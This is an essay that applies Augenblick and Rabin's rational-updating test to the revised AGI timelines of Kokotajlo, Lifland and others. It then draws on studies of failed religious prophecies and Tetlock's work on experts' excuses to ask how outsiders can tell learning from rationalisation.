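The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the martingale property into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). People who keep changing their minds rationally should, on average, become more certain. Someone who swings back and forth for years and ends up as unsure as before has probably been overreacting.

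The test compares the movement in a person's probability with the reduction in their uncertainty. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when the person is certain either way. In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of news comes in.

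They illustrate this with two fair coins tossed one after the other. An observer starts with a 25% probability that both will land heads.

| Result | Observer's probability of two heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

In the first row, the changes are 0.25 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.3125. The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The observer's uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero. The average movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty, although the two differ in every row.

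The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. Too much movement therefore means that the person's probability keeps moving back towards 50%.

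Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by a certain date goes from 50% to 35% and then to 55%. The movement is 0.15² + 0.20², or 0.0625. Uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0025, from 0.25 to 0.2475. The movement is 25 times the reduction in uncertainty, which looks bad.

All of that excess came from the second change. When p is 50%, the factor (2p − 1) is zero, so movement equals uncertainty reduction whatever probability the forecaster gives next. This is a problem for testing AGI forecasts, because a median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. If a forecaster's median is the end of 2031, the next probability they give for that deadline will pass the test even if they chose it at random.

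### How much evidence the test needs

The second change isn't enough to show that the forecaster is irrational either. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, movement averages 0.25 by the time the answer is known. Movement can't be negative, so the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 5%, since a larger chance would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit: the level of movement that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of reaching is no higher than about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that it is about 1.31.

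The series of 50%, 35% and 55% has a movement of 0.0625, far below all of these thresholds. Each 20-point swing adds 0.04, so reaching 1.31 would take 33 such swings, or more than eight years of quarterly revisions.

Showing that someone's forecasts moved too little to be rational is even harder. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, with a small chance of one each day. As days pass without a gaffe, an observer's confidence that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. The movement is almost zero, but the observer's revisions are rational because a gaffe would have caused a sudden large drop.

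Waiting for AGI is similar, except that the sudden event would be AGI's arrival. Suppose someone's probability of AGI by a deadline five years away falls from 50% to zero in 60 equal monthly steps. The movement is only about 0.004, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. A rational forecaster might well revise this way if AGI could have arrived suddenly in any month and never did, even though critics often find a slow, one-way decline the most suspicious pattern.

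Small changes can also be a sign of good forecasting. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* recommends them in its title. A one-point change contributes 0.0001 to movement, so a person who only moved one point at a time would need 2,500 changes, on average, to get from 50% to certainty. Commenters correctly objected that the martingale property doesn't require small steps, since a forecaster who makes a few large jumps can also satisfy it.

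The test works much better with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who gave almost 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random reporting errors probably don't explain this, since a forecaster at 50% would typically have had to misreport their belief by about 13 points. Among people who made many forecasts, those who moved too much in the first half of a year usually did so again in the second half (a correlation of 0.71), so moving too much seems to be a lasting habit.

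It's reasonable to suspect AI forecasters of the same habit, but the 20% is an average over a large group and doesn't show which members overreact. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which takes about a dozen questions that start at 50% and are followed until the answer is known. In simulations of people who slightly underreacted to news, the test detected the underreaction 13% of the time with ten complete series of probabilities and 63% of the time with a hundred, whereas an AGI forecaster has only one incomplete series.

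Passing the test wouldn't show that a forecaster was right, either. Someone who reasons perfectly from false assumptions about AI progress can still revise their probabilities correctly.

### Why a list of years proves so little

Most critics have only a list of predicted years to work with, and such a list can't show on its own that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of revised expected values, however wild, there is some situation in which a perfectly rational person would very probably report exactly that series.

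If the true value of something must be 0 or 1, a rational person's expected value for it will almost never bounce between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. But if the true value could be ten billion or minus ten billion, such bouncing can easily be rational. The expected value can be almost sure to fall from 0.99 to 0.01, provided there is a minute chance that it will leap to ten billion instead. Whether a change is suspiciously large therefore depends on how large the other possible changes were. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of those changes, but a date on its own sets no such limit.

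The proof allows extreme outcomes in both directions, but AGI can't arrive in the past, which restricts average dates a little. If the average wait is ten years, a rational forecaster should see at most a 50% chance of ever moving the average date to 20 or more years from today. Forecasters seldom publish averages, though, and critics nearly always quote medians, which can change in even stranger ways.

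Another of Augenblick and Rabin's examples shows how strange a rational series of revisions can look. Two politicians take turns to speak, and each speech has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a gaffe that loses the election. A politician's chance of winning is just under 50% before speaking and just over 50% after speaking without a gaffe. There is a 90% chance that they will get through a hundred speeches without one. In that case the favourite changes after every speech, although the probabilities never move by more than a twentieth of a percentage point.

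The example also works with two theories in place of the politicians, one on which AGI comes by 2030 and another on which it comes after 2060. Researchers alternate between testing the two, and each experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refuting the theory it tests. The forecaster's median would probably jump back and forth by 30 years a hundred times in a row, and every jump would be rational.

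Real forecasts are rarely so extreme, but Kokotajlo's early record has a milder version of the same effect. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30%, and by early 2020 he had raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project later translated these forecasts into medians of roughly 2070 and 2050. A ten-point change in probability, which is a movement of only 0.01, therefore shifted the median by about twenty years.

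Critics can test revisions more strictly if the forecaster also publishes how uncertain the date is. From the first forecast until AI arrives, the squared changes in a rational forecaster's average date should add up, on average, to the initial variance. People who give narrow ranges therefore have much less room to revise their dates. Suppose someone's average date moves from 2035 to 2041, a squared change of 36. If they began with a standard deviation of two years, the variance was 4, and a rational forecaster had at most a 4/36, or 11%, chance of moving that much. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the variance was 400 and the change is unremarkable.

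A list of dates can still discredit a forecaster if the dates were real deadlines. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* found it suspicious that Amodei predicted something like AGI in two to three years and gave the same estimate 20 months later. The commenter compared this with Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away.

If Amodei thought the chance of arrival was the same each year and had a median wait of two and a half years, there was a 63% chance that the first 20 months would pass without AGI, and he should then have given the same median wait again. But if Musk meant each time that success within a year was at least 50% likely, the chance of ten failures in a row was at most about one in a thousand. Critics can multiply the chances because Musk made each prediction after the previous one had failed. Those failures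 are enough to discredit his forecasts, so critics don't need a theory of how he should have revised his dates.

### Kokotajlo's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians, with quotations and links for many of the entries. Where a forecaster named only a year, it assumed the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's record looks like this:

| When | Median | Stated basis or reason |
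| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a "point of no return", not AGI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gap between passing tests and doing real work |
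| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The group had just published a new forecasting model |

Kokotajlo suspected that Lifland and Jurkovic's argument wasn't the only reason he revised his forecast in February 2025. He wrote that it probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had already shaped his intuitions.

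His date has moved both earlier and later, so it doesn't always recede. It moved earlier by more than 40 years between 2018 and 2022, stayed at 2027 for two years, and then moved later by about three and a half years. In 2026 it moved earlier again.

Kokotajlo gave the date 2030 in both November 2020 and January 2026, but for different events. The 2020 date was for the point of no return, and the 2026 date was for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The point of no return could come well before such AI or after it, so we can't tell from these two statements whether his view of AGI had changed. Even if both dates had been for AGI, the expected wait would have halved, from about ten years to five, so the repeated date would not by itself show that he had learned nothing in five years.

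His move to later dates during 2025 needs more explanation. Between February 2025 and January 2026, his median moved about two and a half years later. If he had thought AGI equally likely in every year, waiting would have moved it by only 11 months. The rest had to come from news or arguments, and he did name some when he made the changes. We can't tell from the dates alone whether they were good enough.

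All four of his changes in that period were in the same direction. This could mean he reacts too slowly, in which case an observer could have predicted the later changes from the earlier ones. But four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, and the passing of time was pushing the date later anyway.

### Lifland's revisions

Lifland began with later dates than Kokotajlo and has given more of his reasons.

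| When | Median | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Karnofsky's forecast; he thought people who work on AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | About 2050 | AI did far better than he expected on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He has forgotten, but probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
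| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished models gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | His own adjustments to that model |

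His median moved earlier by 29 years over four years, then later by about three and a half years over nine months. The reasons vary a lot in quality, from MATH scores that anyone can look up to the extent of his social circle's influence on him in 2024, which nobody can check. He deserves credit for admitting to that influence and to forgetting.

The 2021 entry was for transformative AI, so the first change in the list may partly reflect a change of milestone. The entries from December 2024 on also depend on the group's models. When Lifland corrects an error in a model, his forecast can change without any news about AI. A perfectly rational person would never need such corrections, but real people do, and correcting a known error is better than leaving it in place.

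### The shifts of 2026

The group's figures for an Automated Coder form a separate series, because it expects that milestone before AGI.

| Median for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. A reader who compared Kokotajlo's January median for AGI (December 2030) with his August median for Automated Coder would find a jump of three years, but about one of those years is the gap between the two milestones. Rodriguez and Cox report a median for a third event, the full automation of AI research, in their 2026 summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours.

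The AI Futures Project gave commercial reasons for the April change as well as the faster growth in time horizons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In August, the group added two ways of predicting an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that both gave dates close to the original method's, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They admit that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, though most tried to choose them before looking at the results.

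In August the group also began to assume that nothing would slow development down. That assumption would make the date earlier for any forecaster who had previously allowed for slowdowns, even if they had learned nothing new. The August figures therefore aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones.

Greenblatt's forecasts are better suited to this test because he has given probabilities for a fixed milestone by fixed dates. During 2025 he lowered the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change has a movement of 0.01 and reduces uncertainty by 0.06. For the second, both figures are 0.0025, but they are equal for any single change from 50%. One change to each of two overlapping forecasts is too little to support much of a conclusion, but a decade of such figures on many questions would be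 worth testing.

Random wobbles in stated probabilities also complicate the test. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then thought more carefully and placed them close to Lifland's. The forecaster said, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". If each stated probability is typically off by five points, these errors add about 0.005 to the movement of every revision, twice as much as Greenblatt's five-point change.

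### Copying or a shared surprise

In mid-2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved theirs to earlier ones. They may have been responding to the same news, or they may have copied each other, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

Forecasters certainly copy one another to some extent. Lifland and Greenblatt each helped to change Kokotajlo's mind in 2025. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a participant in a debate says that their own dates depend heavily on whom they have talked with most recently, and names Kokotajlo as one of those people. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used an estimate that the extra speed AI gives programmers was doubling every five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.6 months, but he chose the longer figure partly in deference to Lifland and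 Greenblatt. In the group's simplest model, with his other inputs, that choice delays an Automated Coder by about six months.

Deferring to well-informed people can be rational. Some researchers at AI companies expect to automate their own work soon, and the AI Futures Project counted this as evidence. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in favour. But it is a mistake for a reader to count the same evidence several times.

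Suppose five forecasters each raise their probability of AGI by some date from 30% to 40%. Their published numbers would be the same whether each had independent evidence or four of them copied the fifth. If each had independent evidence, a reader who also started at 30% should combine it all and go to about 80%. If four copied the fifth, the reader should stop at 40%.

In the discussion of Ord's essay for Forethought, one forecaster explains that they usually state probabilities close to their own view, before deferring to other people, to avoid "deference cascades". Deferring would make their median later and their distribution a bit wider. They admit that they can't fully separate their own view from other people's, since it came from talking to many different people.

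Metaculus's AGI median can also move even if nobody has changed their mind, because it combines the forecasts of many people, who can join or leave. Forecasters can often see the crowd's answer before they give their own. A long slide in the median might therefore reflect new evidence, new members or imitation.

Copying can't fully explain the changes in 2026, though. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated recent progress, and these groups don't all take their views from Kokotajlo. A surprise that large would probably move many people's dates in the same direction even if they never spoke to each other.

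Kokotajlo and Lifland haven't converged either. Their medians for an Automated Coder were about two years apart in August 2026, much the same as in January. If either forecaster were mainly copying the other, the gap should have shrunk. A member of the AI Futures Project attributed part of the gap to intuition, saying that 2027 or perhaps 2028 feels right to Kokotajlo when he extrapolates the progress of coding agents, while the member's own instinct is that it will take longer.

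Forecasters could make copying much easier to detect by writing down their probabilities before discussing a new result and publishing them alongside their final ones. The first set would show how far each person moved because of the news, and the difference between the two sets would show how much they influenced each other.

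## What religious groups did when a prophecy failed

Revised dates rarely show that a forecaster is reasoning badly, so critics often turn to psychology. They say that when a prophecy fails, believers explain the failure away and then preach harder than before. This idea comes largely from one book about a small group in 1954. In 2025, a researcher who had read the authors' private notes argued that the book is mostly false.

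### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages. She predicted from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would pick up her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about her in a newspaper. They and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers.

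*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) tells the story, using the pseudonym Marian Keech for Martin. Several times, the group waited for saucers that did not come. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message: the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers had turned most reporters away before the deadline, but now they contacted the press themselves.

Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. Some followers had given up a great deal, including Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job at a university health centre for preaching Martin's message too aggressively. People in that position can't easily drop the belief, so they look for other ways to ease the discomfort. One is to win converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true if more people share it.

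The psychologists expected this only under five conditions, which *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) lists before testing the theory on another group. The believers must be deeply convinced, must have acted on the belief in ways that are hard to undo, and must have the support of fellow believers. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and the believers must have undeniable evidence that it did.

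### What the researchers' notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. Kelly found that Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date, whereas the theory requires a group that hardly recruited before the date and did so eagerly afterwards. In April 1954 Martin wrote down messages telling her to gather friends and tell the world. In September the magazine *Roundhouse* printed a letter that Laughead had sent to fifty or more editors in August, along with news of a planned book of Martin's teachings, and it printed a second letter in October. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the editors published the August letter.

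Kelly also quotes a note by Riecken, dated December 18, that newspaper publicity "has led to a great deal of proselytizing". This is weaker evidence, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then and the psychologists could argue that the effect had begun. But they judged very similar events differently. A salesman of cemetery plots came to the house in early December and got over an hour of instruction, which they treated as part of a quiet period. An Air Force sergeant got an hour and a half on December 18, which they presented as an example of vigorous recruiting.

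The researchers also helped cause the behaviour they were studying. Martin thought Riecken had great spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first attempt to explain the saucers' absence and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory. He then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone, and Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from space. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* estimates that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the members.

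An observer who visited on Christmas Day found nobody in charge and no sign of recruiting, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", though she had sent her followers out to the backyard to meet the saucers. Kelly calls this a recantation, but Martin was changing her account of what she had expected rather than plainly admitting error. Laughead also reinterpreted the prophecy instead of giving it up, suggesting to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

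Within two years Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a catastrophe. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prediction in any of them. But she kept receiving messages for decades. Melton opens his study with one from 1985, which warns of winds, fires and raging floods but gives no date.

### How much of the book survives

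Kelly probably overstates the gap between the book and the archive. Some of his evidence comes from the book itself, which mentions the August letter and describes followers leaving before the last deadline. He also says that the researchers knew their central claims were false. Their notes do show that they knew about the early recruiting and played down their own interference. The book presents a believer's unwillingness to break the seal on a box of prophecies as proof of lasting faith, but according to the notes, Riecken sealed the box himself and gave it to a paid observer. That is serious misconduct, but it doesn't show that the researchers privately thought their theory had failed, because people committed to a theory can misread their own evidence.

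Early responses to Kelly differ. *When the Book about When Prophecy Fails Fails*, a post in Christian Scholar's Review, accepts his verdict and also objects to building a theory on a single case. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting seemed narrow and that he would have liked more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He also doubts that the book's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much. *When Prophecy Fails* had similar defenders before Kelly. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) criticizes scholars for reducing the whole theory to the question of whether believers recruit.

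Kelly answers the point about UFOs by noting that the psychologists set a stricter standard. They counted William Miller's followers as refuted in 1844 without expecting them to give up Christianity. By that standard, only continued belief in the flood prophecy, or in the claim that the flood had been cancelled, would count as persistence, and Martin's group soon stopped defending either. This is a fair reply on behalf of the theory's critics. But Martin also kept trusting the source that had given her the wrong date, which matters at least as much for judging whether people learn from a failed prediction.

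### Other groups that waited

In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the finding. They studied a Pentecostal church whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", had led its members to expect a nuclear attack. About 135 people went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. When they came out, they declared a victory for their faith. Reporters gave them plenty of opportunity to seek converts, but they didn't try to convert anyone.

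Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons for the difference. Outsiders had ridiculed Martin's group much more than the church, which gave its members a stronger motive to justify themselves. The church was also more closely knit, so its members could reassure one another without needing converts.

Balch and colleagues were present when another prophecy failed. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity within an hour. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. They met all five of Festinger's conditions, and some had gone into debt to build shelters.

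In the largest shelter, 5:55 passed almost without comment. Some people slipped out, and others went to a restaurant that evening with one of the researchers, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, but hardly anyone prepared for either. On May 16 he urged his followers to teach the faith as never before and brought a box of his books for them to give away, but nobody took one.

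About 80 people, including some friends and relatives who had never really believed, came to the group's feast on the eve of the predicted war. Attendance fell to 36 at the next feast, in mid-May, and to 11 in late September. In Missoula, only four committed believers had left the faith six months later, but almost everyone in the other three states had.

Balch and colleagues think communication explains much of the difference between the groups. Martin's followers were mostly in one house and heard her explanation within hours. Mrs. Shepard's shelters had an intercom. Jensen's followers were scattered, he had no plan for contacting them, and they spent more than two weeks without an agreed account of what had happened. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and had only three groups to compare.

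The Jehovah's Witnesses, a much larger group, attached hopes to several years, including 1914, 1925 and 1975. Kelly cites two studies of them. Joseph Zygmunt reported in 1970 that the Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg found in 1989 that the disappointment of 1975 had hurt recruitment in the Netherlands. The Witnesses still exist, so a movement can survive a failed prediction that hurts its recruiting.

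The behavior of leaders gives Festinger's theory some support. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) followed Jensen's sect through twenty failed dates. They report that Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, answered each miss with more press releases and more calls to recruit, while ordinary members mostly didn't react as the theory predicts. Even the evidence about leaders needs some caution, because the 1983 study described Jensen's own efforts after the first miss as subdued.

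### How believers explained the failure

Believers usually have to address the missed date, whether or not they recruit. Melton takes three responses from a 1972 article by Zygmunt, and Jensen's sect provides an example of each.

Some groups admit they got the date wrong and set a new one. Jensen did this within days, comparing himself to Noah, who, Jensen said, had predicted the flood more than once before it came.

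Others say that something inside or outside the group disrupted the timetable. Jensen later claimed that God was holding back the war until the sect had recruited 144,000 people. One of his followers thought the members hadn't been ready because "spiritually none of us were strong enough".

A group may also claim that the prophecy came true, at least in part. Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York in November 1992. Three months later, terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", took a season to mean three months, and announced that his prediction had been correct to the second.

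Melton thinks groups usually respond by claiming that the prophecy was fulfilled, normally by reinterpreting the visible event they had predicted as an invisible one. He calls this spiritualisation. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. Several doctors said she was pregnant. No baby came, and Southcott died soon afterwards. One of her followers, George Turner, said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven.

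Nobody could check that claim. But Turner went on to predict that Shiloh would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when Shiloh didn't appear. His rival John Wroe took over much of the movement by teaching that Shiloh would come back after a period of testing with no fixed end, which left no date by which the prediction could fail.

The Millerites tried several of these responses after October 22, 1844. Miller said, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment", but Melton considers him an extreme exception. Some followers worked out new dates, including one in 1854, but fewer people accepted each new date. Others still believed that Christ would return soon but stopped predicting when.

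Hiram Edson, a Millerite in New York State, kept the original date but changed his view of what had happened on it. The Millerites had expected Christ to leave a temple in heaven and come down to earth on October 22. Edson concluded from the Letter to the Hebrews that on that day Christ had instead entered the temple's inner room, where he had work to do before coming to earth. The believers who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists.

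Before Edson reached this conclusion, he and others had spent the morning after the failure praying together and had then set out to comfort disappointed neighbours. Melton calls this reaffirmation, in which a group repairs its friendships and confidence together. He thinks it accompanies spiritualisation and that in the first days believers turn to each other rather than to the public.

### Whether most groups survive

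Melton also holds that failure tends to strengthen religious groups. Lorne Dawson, who reviewed the research in 1999, was more cautious but agreed that many groups survive. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that survivorship bias misled both, because they judged all such groups by the ones that lasted long enough to be noticed.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 100 groups each make a prophecy that fails, and 80 dissolve within months while 20 survive. Scholars later find out about 15 of the survivors, because these still have members to interview and archives to read, but only 4 of the groups that dissolved. The published record will then contain 19 groups, 79% of which survived, although only 20% of the original 100 did.

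Kelly adds that even the published cases don't support the usual view, since the most common outcome is that the group ends. He checked five groups that Melton had used as examples of survival. Two had fallen apart at once, one had lost many of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it no longer existed. Melton and Dawson had also both counted Martin's group as a survivor.

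This is a strong objection to the claim that groups usually survive, but weaker support for the claim in Kelly's title. To show that a failed prophecy was fatal, he would need to know how long similar groups last without one. He notes that flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s often formed and dissolved within a few months. Martin also feared that the authorities would put her in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. Her group might have broken up by 1956 even if it had never named a date.

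Whether a group survived a failed prophecy also depends on what counts as survival. Jensen's sect lost its branches in Wyoming and Arkansas after 1980 but gained new ones in Minnesota and Wisconsin. In 1994, after many more failed prophecies, it had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. Kelly finds that groups do better if they base their prophecies on an accepted authority such as the Bible than if they rely on a leader's private revelations. One likely reason is that believers can blame the interpreter for the error and still trust the text.

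### Signs that outsiders can still use

A reaction to a failed prophecy is evidence of rationalisation only if people who were honestly learning from the failure would be less likely to react that way. Increased recruiting fails this test because people who still sincerely expected a disaster would also keep warning others. The case that made this reaction famous is also unreliable, and later groups mostly didn't recruit more. A group's survival is no better as evidence, because it depends on friendships, money and leadership as well as belief. Setting a later date doesn't distinguish rationalising from learning, because honest forecasters often have to do it too.

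The more useful signs come from comparing what people said before the date with what they said after it.

| Sign | Example | What an outsider needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A visible event becomes an invisible one | Turner's account of Shiloh; Edson's heavenly temple | The original description of the event |
| Believers choose a lesser event as the fulfilment after it happens | Chase and the World Trade Center | A rule, written in advance, for what would count |
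| People deny having made or believed the prediction | Mrs. Shepard's church; some of Jensen's followers | Dated statements from before the deadline |
| The explanations contradict one another | Jensen in May 1980 | All the explanations, in order |
| The leader claims a perfect record | Chase's "100 percent track record" in 1994 | A full list of predictions |

Mrs. Shepard's church reviewed its recorded prophecies and decided they had never predicted an imminent attack. That may have been true of the wording, but 135 people had gone underground because of the prophecies. In Missoula, some people who had been firm believers when the researchers met them insisted within days that they had always been sceptical. Nobody could have contradicted them without notes from April.

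By early May 1980 Jensen had said that the prophecy had come true through worldwide press coverage, that he had been mistaken as Noah was, that God had delayed the war to give people time to listen, and that a Soviet satellite launched on April 29 had set the war in motion. Any one of these explanations might be sincere, but some of them conflict, since a prophecy that had already come true would not need a delay. Together they suggest that he was accepting any explanation that saved the prophecy.

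Hedging is harder to interpret. In the 1990s Chase switched from predicting worldwide catastrophes to predicting smaller disasters, and from 1993 he and Jensen began adding disclaimers before the predicted date. Chase hedged only about *when* New York would burn and still promised that it would "happen as prophesied", so his misses had not made him any less sure of the event. A forecaster who had learned some humility might have made the same two changes.

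People's actions can reveal more than their words. Jensen's sect still talked about the apocalypse as much as ever, but its members no longer spent much on preparing for it. By 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to hit the earth, his followers had taken their shelters apart, and he assured them that three days would be enough to gather supplies.

These examples all come from a few religious groups, although Tetlock found that political experts used similar defences. Researchers haven't measured how often people show the same signs when they are honestly correcting a mistake, so no single sign proves bad faith. An admission of error doesn't prove good faith either. Jensen later told the researchers that he had been "grasping at straws" when he suggested the dates in late May, but he made his prediction about the comet five years after those dates passed.

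## Judging the explanations given for a missed prediction

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political experts' explanations for their failed predictions. He called these explanations belief-system defences, meaning arguments that protect a theory when its prediction fails. Many are reasonable in themselves, but it is hard to tell a good excuse from one the forecaster would have found whatever happened.

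### Experts who were almost right

For a study published in 1998, Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for five-year forecasts and questioned them again once the outcomes were known. In 1988, some experts on the Soviet Union had predicted that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian. After the country broke up in 1991, many of them said they had been almost right, because hardliners had nearly succeeded in a coup that August. Some experts on South Africa had expected white minority rule to continue or become harsher. They tended to say that it easily could have if F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela had not been in charge. Other experts said that they were only off on timing, or that politics is too unpredictable for one miss to mean much.

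Most of the experts who were wrong had barely changed their minds. Those who relied heavily on such defences tended to stay as confident as before, while the others became less confident. The experts who defended themselves most were those who had been surest beforehand and those with a high "need for closure", a preference for quick and definite answers. Tetlock measured need for closure partly with a questionnaire, which included the item "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", and partly by asking why the twentieth century had been so violent and grading how complicated the answers were.

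This doesn't prove that the defences were excuses. The coup might really have come close to succeeding, in which case an expert was right to stay fairly confident. But the experts did apply a double standard. They readily accepted what-ifs that rescued their forecasts, but in another part of the study they were sceptical of what-ifs that threatened their theories. For example, someone who believed that the balance of power had doomed Hitler would deny that different air tactics could have changed the course of the war.

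Tetlock later collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ones and doubt grand theories. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprise, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Hedgehogs learned much faster from success than from failure. According to Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, they changed their confidence by 80% of the required amount when they were right, while foxes changed theirs by 60%. Suppose that a hit should raise someone's confidence in a theory by 20 percentage points and a miss should lower it by 20. After one of each, a fox has gained 12 points and lost 12, while a hedgehog has gained 16 and lost only 4. A hedgehog with a mediocre record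 can therefore grow steadily more confident in the theory.

### Seven defences and when they are sound

The book lists seven defences. The examples in this table are invented.

| Defence | What an AI forecaster might say | When it would be a good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test was flawed | "I assumed that no government would intervene" | The original forecast included the condition, and it failed |
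| An improbable shock | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | The shock was large enough to explain the whole delay |
| A close call | "It could do everything except plan ahead" | People who doubted the forecast agree that it was close |
| Right, but at the wrong time | "It will be here by 2032" | The forecaster had said how late it could be |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI" | The forecaster had given a wide range of dates |
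| The right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late" | The forecaster had called it a warning, not a likely date |
| Bad luck | "I only said 70%" | About 70% of the forecaster's other 70% forecasts came true |

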